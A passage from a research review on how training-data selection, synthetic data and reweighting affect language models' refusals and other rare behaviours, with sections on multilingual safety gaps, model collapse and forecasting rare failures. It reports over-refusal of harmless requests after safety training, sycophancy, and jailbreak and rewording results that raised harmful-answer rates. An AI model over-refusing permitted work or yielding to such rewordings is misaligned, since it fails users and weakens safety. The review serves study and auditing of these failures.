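The smaller model had the opposite result, with English-only data beating balanced data in the six smaller languages. But English-only training also made it answer in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It may have learned to refuse partly by switching languages.

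Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained copies of the smaller model, each on one language and the same number of examples. In Latvian, 6.2% of answers were unsafe after training on English data, compared with 8.1% after training on Latvian data. The model trained on Latvian gave unsafe answers 35% of the time in English. In Czech, 1.2% of answers were unsafe after training on Czech data, compared with 2.4% after training on English data. So native examples are not always better than English ones, at least when the test requests have the same style and cover the same kinds of crime as the training data.

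These languages all have more text than Khmer or Yoruba, and Aziz and colleagues class Polish as high-resource. If English training leaves gaps in Slovenian, it could easily leave larger gaps in languages with less text, but this experiment did not test those languages.

Safety training in one written form of a language can also fail to carry over fully to another. Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five models on harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic, mixed with ordinary examples. The models then refused about 90% to 93% of harmful requests in that form of Arabic, and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. In Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, refusals of harmful requests rose in every model, but only to between 34.8% and 88.6%, and three of the five stayed below 55%. The exact rates are uncertain because the automatic judge was less reliable on Arabizi and some of the converted prompts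 read unnaturally. Still, a developer who tracked refusals only for "Arabic" could easily miss the weaker protection for people who write in Arabizi.

Adding refusals alone is a poor fix. When Zbib and colleagues trained only on refusals in the same experiments, every model was declining more than 80% of harmless requests within 30 training steps.

### Did data selection cause the safety gap?

The refusal rates correlate with the amount of web text in each language, but this doesn't show that data selection caused the gap. Languages with less text also tend to have noisier text, fewer safety examples and perhaps worse translations of the test prompts. Common Crawl shares only approximate what each developer trained on, and none of these studies compared models whose pretraining data came from different selectors.

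Differences between models suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal. In the low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%, although those languages are equally scarce on the web for all three developers. These choices could include data selection, safety training or model design.

The ranking of languages also depends on the test, which scarcity of text alone would not explain. In Miao and colleagues' results for Llama, translated AdvBench requests got unsafe answers more often in Swahili (48.6%) than in Korean (19.2%). On MultiJail, another multilingual set of harmful requests, the rate was higher in Korean (52.4%) than in Swahili (37.8%).

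Missing safety examples are a more direct explanation for at least part of the gap. Krasnodębska and colleagues cut unsafe answers in the smaller languages to below 1% without changing the larger model's pretraining data. A fine-tuning set can leave out a language even when nobody scores the examples by average loss. Gamayun's fine-tuning set, assembled mostly from existing public datasets, has about 2.3 million examples. Roughly 82% are in English and 18% in Russian, with none in the model's other ten languages.

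## What changes when training data are generated instead of selected?

Data selection can only use existing examples, while in data synthesis a model writes new ones. Two methods from 2026 tune what the model writes to raise a target score. This could worsen the neglect of rare behaviors, because the model can keep writing high-scoring examples after a selector would have run out, but neither method's developers tested for this. Synthesis can also deliberately add examples of rare behaviors, and researchers have done so in several experiments, sometimes increasing over-refusal.

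### Differentiating through training

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, tune a generator by reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator, a Llama 3.2 model, writes several paraphrases of each Wikipedia article in a batch.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on the paraphrases. Training multiplies the loss on paraphrase i by a weight wᵢ. Every weight equals 1, so the weights don't affect the result.
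3. The researchers measure a score Φ on the trained model and calculate how fast Φ would rise if wᵢ rose. This means differentiating through the whole training run.
4. That rate is the paraphrase's reward. The generator becomes more likely to write paraphrases that earn more than others of the same article.

The reward is therefore

rᵢ = ∂Φ / ∂wᵢ, at wᵢ = 1

and Thrush and colleagues call it a metagradient. If the target model takes one plain gradient step, the metagradient reduces to the inner product behind ordinary influence scores. With the Adam optimizer it has extra terms, and the method worked well only with Adam.

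The first experiments tested how precisely data could control a model. One generator wrote paraphrases that changed the weights of GPT-2, an older language model, so that a 21-by-21 patch of the weights formed a scannable QR code. Another learned to write an arbitrary 32-character identifier that had appeared in none of its earlier output, so a selector could not have found it in the original paraphrases.

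In a third experiment, Φ rewarded a low loss on short stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles and the instructions were in English, and the instructions didn't mention translation. The generator learned to write in the target language anyway. The researchers then trained a Llama 3.2 model on 10 million tokens of its output and measured perplexity on held-out stories:

| Training data | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
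|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Paraphrases from the untuned generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Text from the tuned generator | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real stories from the same collection | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The generator also dropped what Φ didn't reward. After 119 rounds of tuning for Spanish, its "paraphrase" of one article about an Armenian politician was a story about two characters on a roof that didn't mention him. When Φ rewarded only smaller weights in GPT-2's output layer, the text became gibberish.

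### Rewarding better instructions

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, leave the generator unchanged and tune its instructions instead. A small model, the prompter, reads a document and writes a rubric, which is a list of qualities that a good question and answer about the document should have. A much larger model then follows the rubric to write one question–answer pair. The prompter's reward is

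V · I − 0.1 · (1 − V)

where V is 1 if the pair passes automatic checks of format, triviality and safety, and 0 otherwise. I is the influence score from LESS, calculated on a reference set. The prompter tries five rubrics per document and learns to favor those that earn the most.

For medicine, Fan and colleagues started with about 26,000 documents and used 1,273 MedQA exam questions as the reference set. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting pairs, and compared the influence reward with one based on quality ratings. They also tried smaller reference sets. The last column is the mean over six benchmarks, four of which are shown:

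| Reward for the prompter | MMLU-Pro (health) | HealthBench | PubMedQA | MedQA | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.0 | 70.1 | 65.9 | 51.5 | 45.3 |
| Quality ratings | 53.2 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
| Influence, 100 random questions | 52.4 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| Influence, 100 questions covering many skills | 56.0 | 74.3 | 73.9 | 53.3 | 50.5 |
| Influence, all 1,273 questions | 57.0 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 58.8 | 53.4 |

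The MedQA scores are inflated because the same questions served as both reference set and test, but the other gains don't have this problem. With 100 random reference questions, the mean score rose by 1.4 points while the score on HealthBench, where a judge model grades the answers, fell by 2.5. Results from such small sets varied a lot, so the fall may be noise. Developers should still worry about this pattern, in which a rising mean hides a drop on one benchmark.

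### Could generation make neglect worse?

Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples contains 2,000 excellent algebra problems, and the training set is limited to 5,000 examples. A selector that favors algebra takes all 2,000 and must fill the other 3,000 places with lower-scoring examples, which may include some refusals. A generator can write 5,000 excellent algebra problems, which would leave no room for refusals.

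Generated text may also lack useful content that nobody asked for. A real tutoring conversation might include the tutor correcting a student's false assumption, and a selector that keeps the conversation for its algebra also keeps the correction. A generator tuned for algebra isn't rewarded for including one, just as the Spanish generator wasn't rewarded for keeping the politician. If some style of writing raises the algebra score while weakening refusals, the generator can produce as much of it as increases the reward.

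This argument is an inference, since neither team measured refusals or honesty. Thrush and colleagues tuned a separate generator for each language and did not report what happened to the other languages. Fan and colleagues reported results for each benchmark but not for rare groups within a benchmark.

Some features of the methods would limit the drift. OptimSyn ties each question to a document and penalizes the prompter for moving too far from its starting point. The model that writes the answers has had safety training, and some of that behavior may carry over. OptimSyn also excludes harmful topics, which keeps dangerous answers out of the data but probably also leaves it without examples of declining harmful requests.

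### How rare items disappear by chance

Rare items can vanish from generated data even when no reward disfavors them. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied successive generations of models, each trained on the output of earlier ones. They called the resulting decline "model collapse" and found that the rare cases in the tails of the distribution tend to disappear first.

Sampling alone can remove a rare item from generated training data, just as it can leave a rare group out of a small reference set. If an item makes up 1 in 1,000 examples and a model generates 1,000 examples to train its successor, there is about a 37% chance that the item is missing. If the successor exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, it will never generate a missing item, so the loss is permanent. The chance that the item has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after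 ten. Averaged over many runs, the item's frequency stays at 1 in 1,000, because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives.

Real language models can sometimes produce text that wasn't in their training data, so they may lose rare items more slowly. But developers often make models favor likely words when generating text, which removes rare ones faster. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns against this practice.

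### Does mixing in real data help?

New human data can restore a lost item. If 100 of the 1,000 examples in each round are new human ones, a lost item has about a 10% chance of returning in any round. Reusing the same 100 human examples protects an item only if it is among them.

Theory broadly supports mixing real and synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) describes a framework in which adding real data at every round keeps test error bounded over any number of rounds. It also recounts earlier experiments in which reusing a small part of the original data failed to prevent collapse. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives that test error follows a U-shaped curve as the share of synthetic data grows, so some synthetic data can help but too much hurts.

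*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) proves a minimum rate of human data for stable training, because an earlier bound could become meaningless for models with very many dimensions. Another proposal is to keep all the old data and add each round's output to it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that this cannot improve performance from round to round, even if it prevents a decline.

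These results protect rare behaviors less than they seem to, because average error can stay bounded even when the tail of the distribution is missing. *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats a list of eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in average error and the underrepresentation of rare cases, sometimes called coverage collapse. A proof about average error doesn't settle whether coverage collapse occurs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* therefore recommends keeping a permanent set of human data, using it in every round, and reducing the synthetic share when performance on rare cases gets worse.

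### Writing rare examples on purpose

A developer who knows which behavior is missing can have a model write examples of it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) while pretraining 1.7-billion-parameter models. They had a Llama model rewrite moderately harmful web pages with context about the harm. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and then into moral lessons.

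All the models later received the same kind of safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics. The researchers then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
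| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text from the training data made the models less safe, perhaps because they never learned to recognize it. Excluding harmful topics, as OptimSyn does, may therefore not be enough.

Reports differ on whether synthetic safety data makes models less helpful or capable. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although their introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same synthetic data and found that models given it earlier complied with more harmless requests under ordinary sampling. Average capability was 37.2% when the data was present from the start and 36.1% with safe text alone.

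In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that Maini and colleagues' released model was helpful on 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for their own baseline. On a test of following precise instructions, it scored 13.1% against the baseline's 27.4%. The researchers attribute the lower scores to severe over-refusal. But the models differed in more than their safety data, and the released one had trained on six times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that the synthetic data caused the difference.

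A small share of synthetic text can have a large effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, equal to about 1% of the pretraining data. They asked 6.9-billion-parameter models to choose between a good and a bad action in written scenarios covering deception, sycophancy and similar problems. Bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. Average capability fell by at most four points. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in conversation, so these figures probably overstate the practical benefit.

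Targeted data has also reduced sycophancy directly. In one experiment, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained a small model on questions presented both with and without pressure, always with the correct answer as the target. The model's sycophancy rate fell from 24% to 1% without a loss of accuracy. The test had only 100 questions, which seem to have been the same type as the training questions.

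Languages with little data are harder, because the generator may write them badly. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, translated 10,000 English safety examples into Hausa by machine and had people correct 3,000 of them. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples, and another model judged the results. In the last column, 1 would mean that every refusal was in good Hausa:

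| Training | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.02 |
| 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.24 |
| All 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.35 |
| All 10,000, then preference training | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.04 |

Lemofouet and colleagues' judge counted every response to a harmful request as a refusal, even before training. By contrast, Aziz and colleagues' Qwen model refused only 28.8% of harmful requests in six other low-resource languages. The scoring may explain much of the gap, because Lemofouet and colleagues' judge marked answers only as safe or unsafe, and the untrained model often failed to engage with the Hausa prompt.

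Fine-tuning therefore improved how the model refused, but it also made the model over-refuse much more often. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations reduced the over-refusal and improved the language, so the larger quantity of data partly made up for the noise. Preference training nearly removed the extra over-refusal but undid almost all of the improvement in language quality.

Synthesis may repair some of the over-refusal it causes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the features of harmful training prompts that set off refusals, then generates harmless prompts with the same features. Mixing 248 of these into safety training gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than mixing in about 22,000 ordinary instructions. With the ordinary instructions, one Llama model's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 10% to 67% on one benchmark.

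## How can a neglected behavior be detected?

A developer can restore missing examples only after noticing that something is missing, and an average score rarely reveals it. Suppose 1% of the questions in a test check whether a model declines harmful requests, and training on newly selected data lowers its score on those questions by 20 points. The total score falls by

0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points

A 0.2-point drop is smaller than the spread of 0.3 to 0.5 points between random seeds in Zeng and colleagues' task scores. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, a developer would need about 63 runs of each selector for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

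Reporting the refusal questions separately removes the dilution, but the score is then based on few questions. If the whole test has 1,000 questions, only ten concern harmful requests, so a 20-point fall in the refusal score means two more wrong answers.

### How many prompts does a separate test need?

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is

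(1 − p)ⁿ

If a test of n prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test of 300 prompts without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the model fails once in 10,000 prompts, the same test will miss the problem 97% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance of a clean result for tests of several sizes:

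| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, enough to catch at least one failure almost every time if a model fails on 1% of such prompts. If the model fails on only 1 in 10,000, a test would need nearly 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a failure.

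Real tests are weaker than these figures suggest, because many of their prompts are variations on the same few templates. If 520 prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts. A result with no failures also applies only to prompts like those tested. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

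Comparing two models can take more prompts than checking one. By the standard sample-size formula, a test needs about 355 harmful prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8.2-point refusal gap between Zeng and colleagues' loss and quality selectors. It needs about 1,400 per model to detect the 4.3-point gap between loss and random selection. Variation between training runs increases both numbers.

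### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to contain

A developer can also measure how close a model comes to failing. A model that refuses a request once might comply on the thousandth attempt, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

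They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the upper end of many distributions follows a simple pattern:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ a · ψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n deployment prompts should then score about where the share equals 1/n:

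ψ(n) ≈ −(log n + b) / a

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompts became ten times rarer. A straight line in ψ means it will shrink by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have about a 0.2% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A user who kept sending the 1.7% prompt would get a harmful answer after about 60 attempts on average, even though the developer might never have seen a harmful answer.

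The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

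Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, so the method's accuracy over billions of prompts is an extrapolation.

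*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any answer that a judge model marks as harmful, rather than the probability of a fixed sentence. The method samples answers from an unsafe version of the model, made by altering its activations, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. An answer that is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one hundredth of an answer. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and the method also worked for sycophancy. It requires access to the model's parameters, and any errors by the judge carry over into the estimate.

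Their results show how much testing only one answer per prompt can miss. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia into a harmless-looking paraphrase also raised another model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

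The forecasts can fail when a test lacks a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) forecasts how likely a model is to begin its reply to a toxic user message with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models tested. In another experiment, users tried to extract a secret password, and 0.32% of the attempts were specially optimized attacks. A test of 44 attempts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, in which case the fitted line describes only the milder attempts. A neglected language or topic could cause the same error.

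Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that its failures follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password experiment. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score less informative, because the model might instead fail in a way the score doesn't measure.

No single method is best for estimating very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on tiny models for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, while the paper's own less biased method often did better when both errors were penalized equally.

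### Why loss is a poor substitute for behavior

Loss is easier to measure than behavior, and it predicts some things well. When *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs with the same model and dataset, those with lower validation loss tended to produce better answers, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. But how well loss predicts performance depends on the examples used to measure it. In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), loss on a set of evaluation tasks closely tracked accuracy on other tasks, while loss on general pretraining text tracked it much less closely.

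Even the average loss on refusals can barely change when a model starts refusing much less often. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose a reference refusal has 200 tokens, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of its first token from 0.9 to 0.3. The loss on that token rises by 1.10, but the average over the answer rises by only 0.0055. The loss on the other 199 tokens may barely change, because each is scored with the correct opening already in place. In real use, the model writes its own opening, and it may now begin by complying 70% of the time. If refusals make up 1% of the reference set, the average loss over the whole set rises by 0.000055.

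Experiments with other changes to models show similar gaps. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) stored models' intermediate results at lower precision. In most models, safety behavior collapsed at settings where perplexity was still close to normal. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tried to repair the damage from a text watermark by generating several answers and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity. This did not reliably restore safety or truthfulness.

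Loss can also rise while performance improves. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss began to rise. A model gets such a question right if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives, however low that probability is.

### Refusal needs two tests

Measuring refusals directly can mislead too, if the test contains only harmful requests. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Adding harmless requests exposes this only if the developer reports the refusal rate for each kind of request separately. If a model's refusal rate rises by 5 percentage points on both kinds, its average accuracy over equal numbers of each stays the same.

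*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that longer training could reduce over-refusal while making the model comply with more harmful requests. Over-refusal was also the least stable measure, differing by up to 8 points between two seeds on one test.

### A minimal audit

To audit a selector, a developer can fine-tune copies of one model on different selections from the same pool. The number of tokens and the training settings must be the same for every copy. One copy should train on a random selection, to separate the selector's effect from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Testing the original model as well shows whether fine-tuning failed to teach a behavior or damaged one the model already had. Zeng and colleagues also recommend controlling for topic. If a selector favors coding examples, they compare it with a random selection that has the same share of coding examples, which isolates differences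 in style and safety content.

Each selection needs several training runs, preferably with the same seeds for every selector. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Some of that range came from randomness in the answers rather than in training, but the full range is wider than the refusal gap between Zeng and colleagues' loss and quality selectors. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test, so the usual error bar would have been far too small.

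If the selector chooses pretraining data, the developer would ideally repeat pretraining too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in different orders. The dataset accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. These estimates are rough, but they show that a developer could easily mistake a lucky run for better data.

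Which jailbreaks worked depended even more on the pretraining run. The same attack template was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the dataset. An audit that reuses a few attacks that worked on one model could therefore make the next model look safer than it is.

The developer should report results for each language, topic and type of request, including the number of prompts and failures. Testing many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has. Retesting the flagged groups on new prompts is a simple way to check whether the changes are real.

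An automated judge also needs checking, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful. If the model fails once in 1,000 prompts, then 10,000 answers will include about 10 real failures, and the judge will wrongly flag about 200 safe answers. People should read the flagged answers and a random sample of the others, without knowing which selector produced them. Chang and colleagues did a blind check of 1,200 responses. The two readers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their labels confirmed the pattern the judge had found, with a somewhat smaller effect.

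Finally, the audit should cover the version that users will receive. Developers often compress models before release. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which compression changed refusal rates by up to 57 points in some versions, but by no more than 3 in versions that used one common format.

### Finding groups that nobody has labeled

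A developer who lacks group labels can start with topic clusters. A program converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups examples with similar lists. The developer can check whether a selector drops some clusters and whether the model does badly on them. But a refusal and a compliant answer to the same chemistry question may end up in the same cluster. Zeng and colleagues' measure of the selector's effect on answer length fell only from 12.3 to 10.8 when they balanced topics, but fell to 4.4 when they balanced style.

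Attribute classifiers, which can use simple rules or another language model, detect features such as refusal wording, hedging or agreement with the user. They find behaviors that occur across different topics, but only those the developer has listed. Zeng and colleagues warn that the classifiers' labels are noisy for subtle behaviors such as correcting a false premise. A classifier that works on English refusals might also miss refusals in Khmer.

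Another approach is to train a first model and use the examples it gets wrong as a stand-in for a neglected group. Just Train Twice, which Schwarzer and Niekum list among methods that train for the worst cases, does this, so nobody has to name the group in advance. However, the errors will include mislabeled and garbled examples, and they won't include a behavior that the first model gets right but later training destroys. Grouping safety examples by how easily a model forgets them addresses the second problem.

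None of these methods can find a behavior that is missing from the data and that nobody thought to test. Reading a random sample of conversations without a fixed checklist might reveal one, much as OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update.

There are even limits on how common an unseen problem can be. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops bounds for the most common category that never appeared in a sample. A simple bound of this kind follows from the fact that at most 1/p separate categories can each have a frequency of p or more. The chance that n conversations miss any of them is therefore at most

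(1 − p)ⁿ / p

If a kind of behavior never appears in a sample of 300 conversations, we can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in no more than about 2.2% of similar conversations, even if nobody named it in advance. This limit is weaker than the 1% limit for a behavior named in advance, and it holds only if whoever reads the conversations would recognize the behavior as something new.

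## Does giving rare data more weight solve the problem?

When an audit shows that a model is neglecting a behavior, the simplest fix is to give examples of that behavior more weight in training. For refusals, this can work with surprisingly little data, but it often also makes the model decline harmless requests more frequently. Extra weight helps much less when the developer has only a few distinct examples.

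### Three ways to change a group's share

Suppose group k makes up a share pₖ of the training data, and a developer wants it to count as if its share were qₖ. Fixed reweighting keeps the data as it is and multiplies the loss on each of the group's examples by

wₖ = qₖ / pₖ

Upsampling leaves the loss alone and draws the group's examples more often, so that they fill a share qₖ of the average batch. The expected gradient is the same either way:

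Σₖ pₖ · wₖ · Gₖ = Σₖ qₖ · Gₖ

But reweighting and upsampling differ because each training step uses a small random batch. Suppose refusals make up 1% of the data and the developer wants them to count as 10%. With reweighting, 53% of batches of 64 examples contain no refusals, and in the others each refusal counts ten times. With upsampling, only 0.1% of batches contain none. The variance in the refusals' total weight is eleven times higher with reweighting. Developers often cap the size of the gradient at each step, which would shrink some of the occasional large gradients from refusals and give refusals less weight than intended.

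Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups. If 1,000 of the 100,000 examples in a pool are refusals, a developer who wanted refusals to make up 10% of the data would keep only 9,000 of the other 99,000. Upsampling would keep the whole pool, but in a run of 100,000 examples the model would train on each refusal ten times.

Developers can also change the weights by accident. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, describes a problem in common training software. The software gave equal weight either to each example or to each token, depending on how it split up a batch. If a batch contains a 20-token refusal and a 380-token answer, the refusal gets half the weight when examples are weighted equally, but only 5% when tokens are. The Tulu team weighted tokens equally because this generally worked better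 on its early data mixtures.

### Why weights can stop mattering

Weights matter when a model can't fit both common and rare examples. Suppose the loss for each example is a parameter's squared distance from a target, which is 0 for a common example and 1 for a rare one. The best value for the parameter is 0.01 if the rare example has 1% of the weight, and 0.5 if it has half.

If each example instead has its own parameter, the model can fit both perfectly, and the best solution is the same for any positive weights. The weights affect only how quickly training reaches it. With a learning rate of 0.1, raising the rare example's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the error remaining after 100 steps from 82% of its initial value to 13%. After 10,000 steps, the error is practically zero with either weight.

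In 2019, Byrd and Lipton reported that giving some examples more weight affected image classifiers early in training, but the effect faded with further passes over the data. Zhai and colleagues later proved that a broad family of reweighting methods, including some that adapt the weights to the group the model performs worst on, can produce much the same model as ordinary training. Their proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks that can fit every training example. Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, helps only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting every example.

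*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for simple classifiers, discarding data can work where weighting fails. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, long training with the standard loss leads to the boundary with the widest margin. In one dimension, this boundary lies halfway between the two nearest examples of opposite classes. Changing an example's weight doesn't change its position, so the boundary stays where it is, but removing the example can shift the boundary.

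Suppose the classes follow bell curves centered at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 examples of the first class, the one nearest the second class typically lies about 3.7 from its center, at −0.3. With 100 examples of the second class, the one nearest the first typically lies about 2.3 from its center, at 1.7. The boundary falls midway between these two points, at 0.7 instead of 0, and the error rate on the rare class is about 15 times what it would be at 0. Cutting the common class to 100 examples makes the two sides symmetrical.

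Subsampling helps only if the data have tails. If each class were spread evenly between fixed limits, extra examples would barely widen its observed range, so subsampling would offer no advantage. Chaudhuri and colleagues found support for the theory on two image datasets commonly used to test worst-group error.

### Do these results carry over to language models?

The main assumption does not hold in pretraining. A language model typically trains on most of its text about once, and it never fits that text perfectly because no model can predict every next word. Its capacity is also limited, which is why the biographies' share mattered so much in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Weights should therefore have a lasting effect in pretraining, as they do in the toy model with one shared parameter.

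Fine-tuning is closer to the conditions the older theory assumes, because the datasets are smaller and developers often make several passes over them (two for Tulu). A model trained many times on a small set of refusals may fit them all, and giving them more weight would then add little. This is an inference from the theory, and none of the safety experiments below compares reweighting, upsampling and subsampling at the same share.

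### How much safety data is enough?

The Tulu 3 fine-tuning mixture has 939,344 prompts, including 110,983 (about 12%) for safety. When the team removed all the safety data, the eight-billion-parameter model's average on its safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its other eleven scores fell by only 0.6 points on average. *Tulu 3* therefore describes safety as "orthogonal" to the other skills. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add safety data, but anyone who selects data by the other scores would see little reason to keep it.

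Removing 100,000 ordinary chat examples instead raised the safety score to 95.2. It also raised the safety data's share from 11.8% to 13.2%, so the gain could have come from the larger share or from removing chat data that had weakened refusals.

Even a large share of safety data in fine-tuning did not prevent the safety score from falling later. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised the same model's overall average from 60.6 to 65.1, while its safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5. About 15% of the pool of prompts for preference training concerned safety.

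A group's share can also shrink because the rest of the dataset grows. CoCoNot, a collection about when a model should not comply, supplied 10,983 examples to Tulu 3. According to a breakdown that Tice and colleagues reproduce, it supplied 10,957 of the roughly 2.1 million examples in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. Its share therefore fell from 1.2% to 0.5%. CoCoNot is only one source of safety data, so the total share of safety data may not have fallen as much.

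Much smaller amounts of safety data can be enough for simple harmful requests. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) combined 20,000 ordinary instructions with 100 to 1,000 safety examples. They compared two kinds of safety example. One paired harmful requests with safe replies, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The other paired them with harmful replies and used a loss that penalized the model for predicting words close in meaning to those in the replies.

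The table gives the number of harmful responses to 518 test requests, summed over four test sets:

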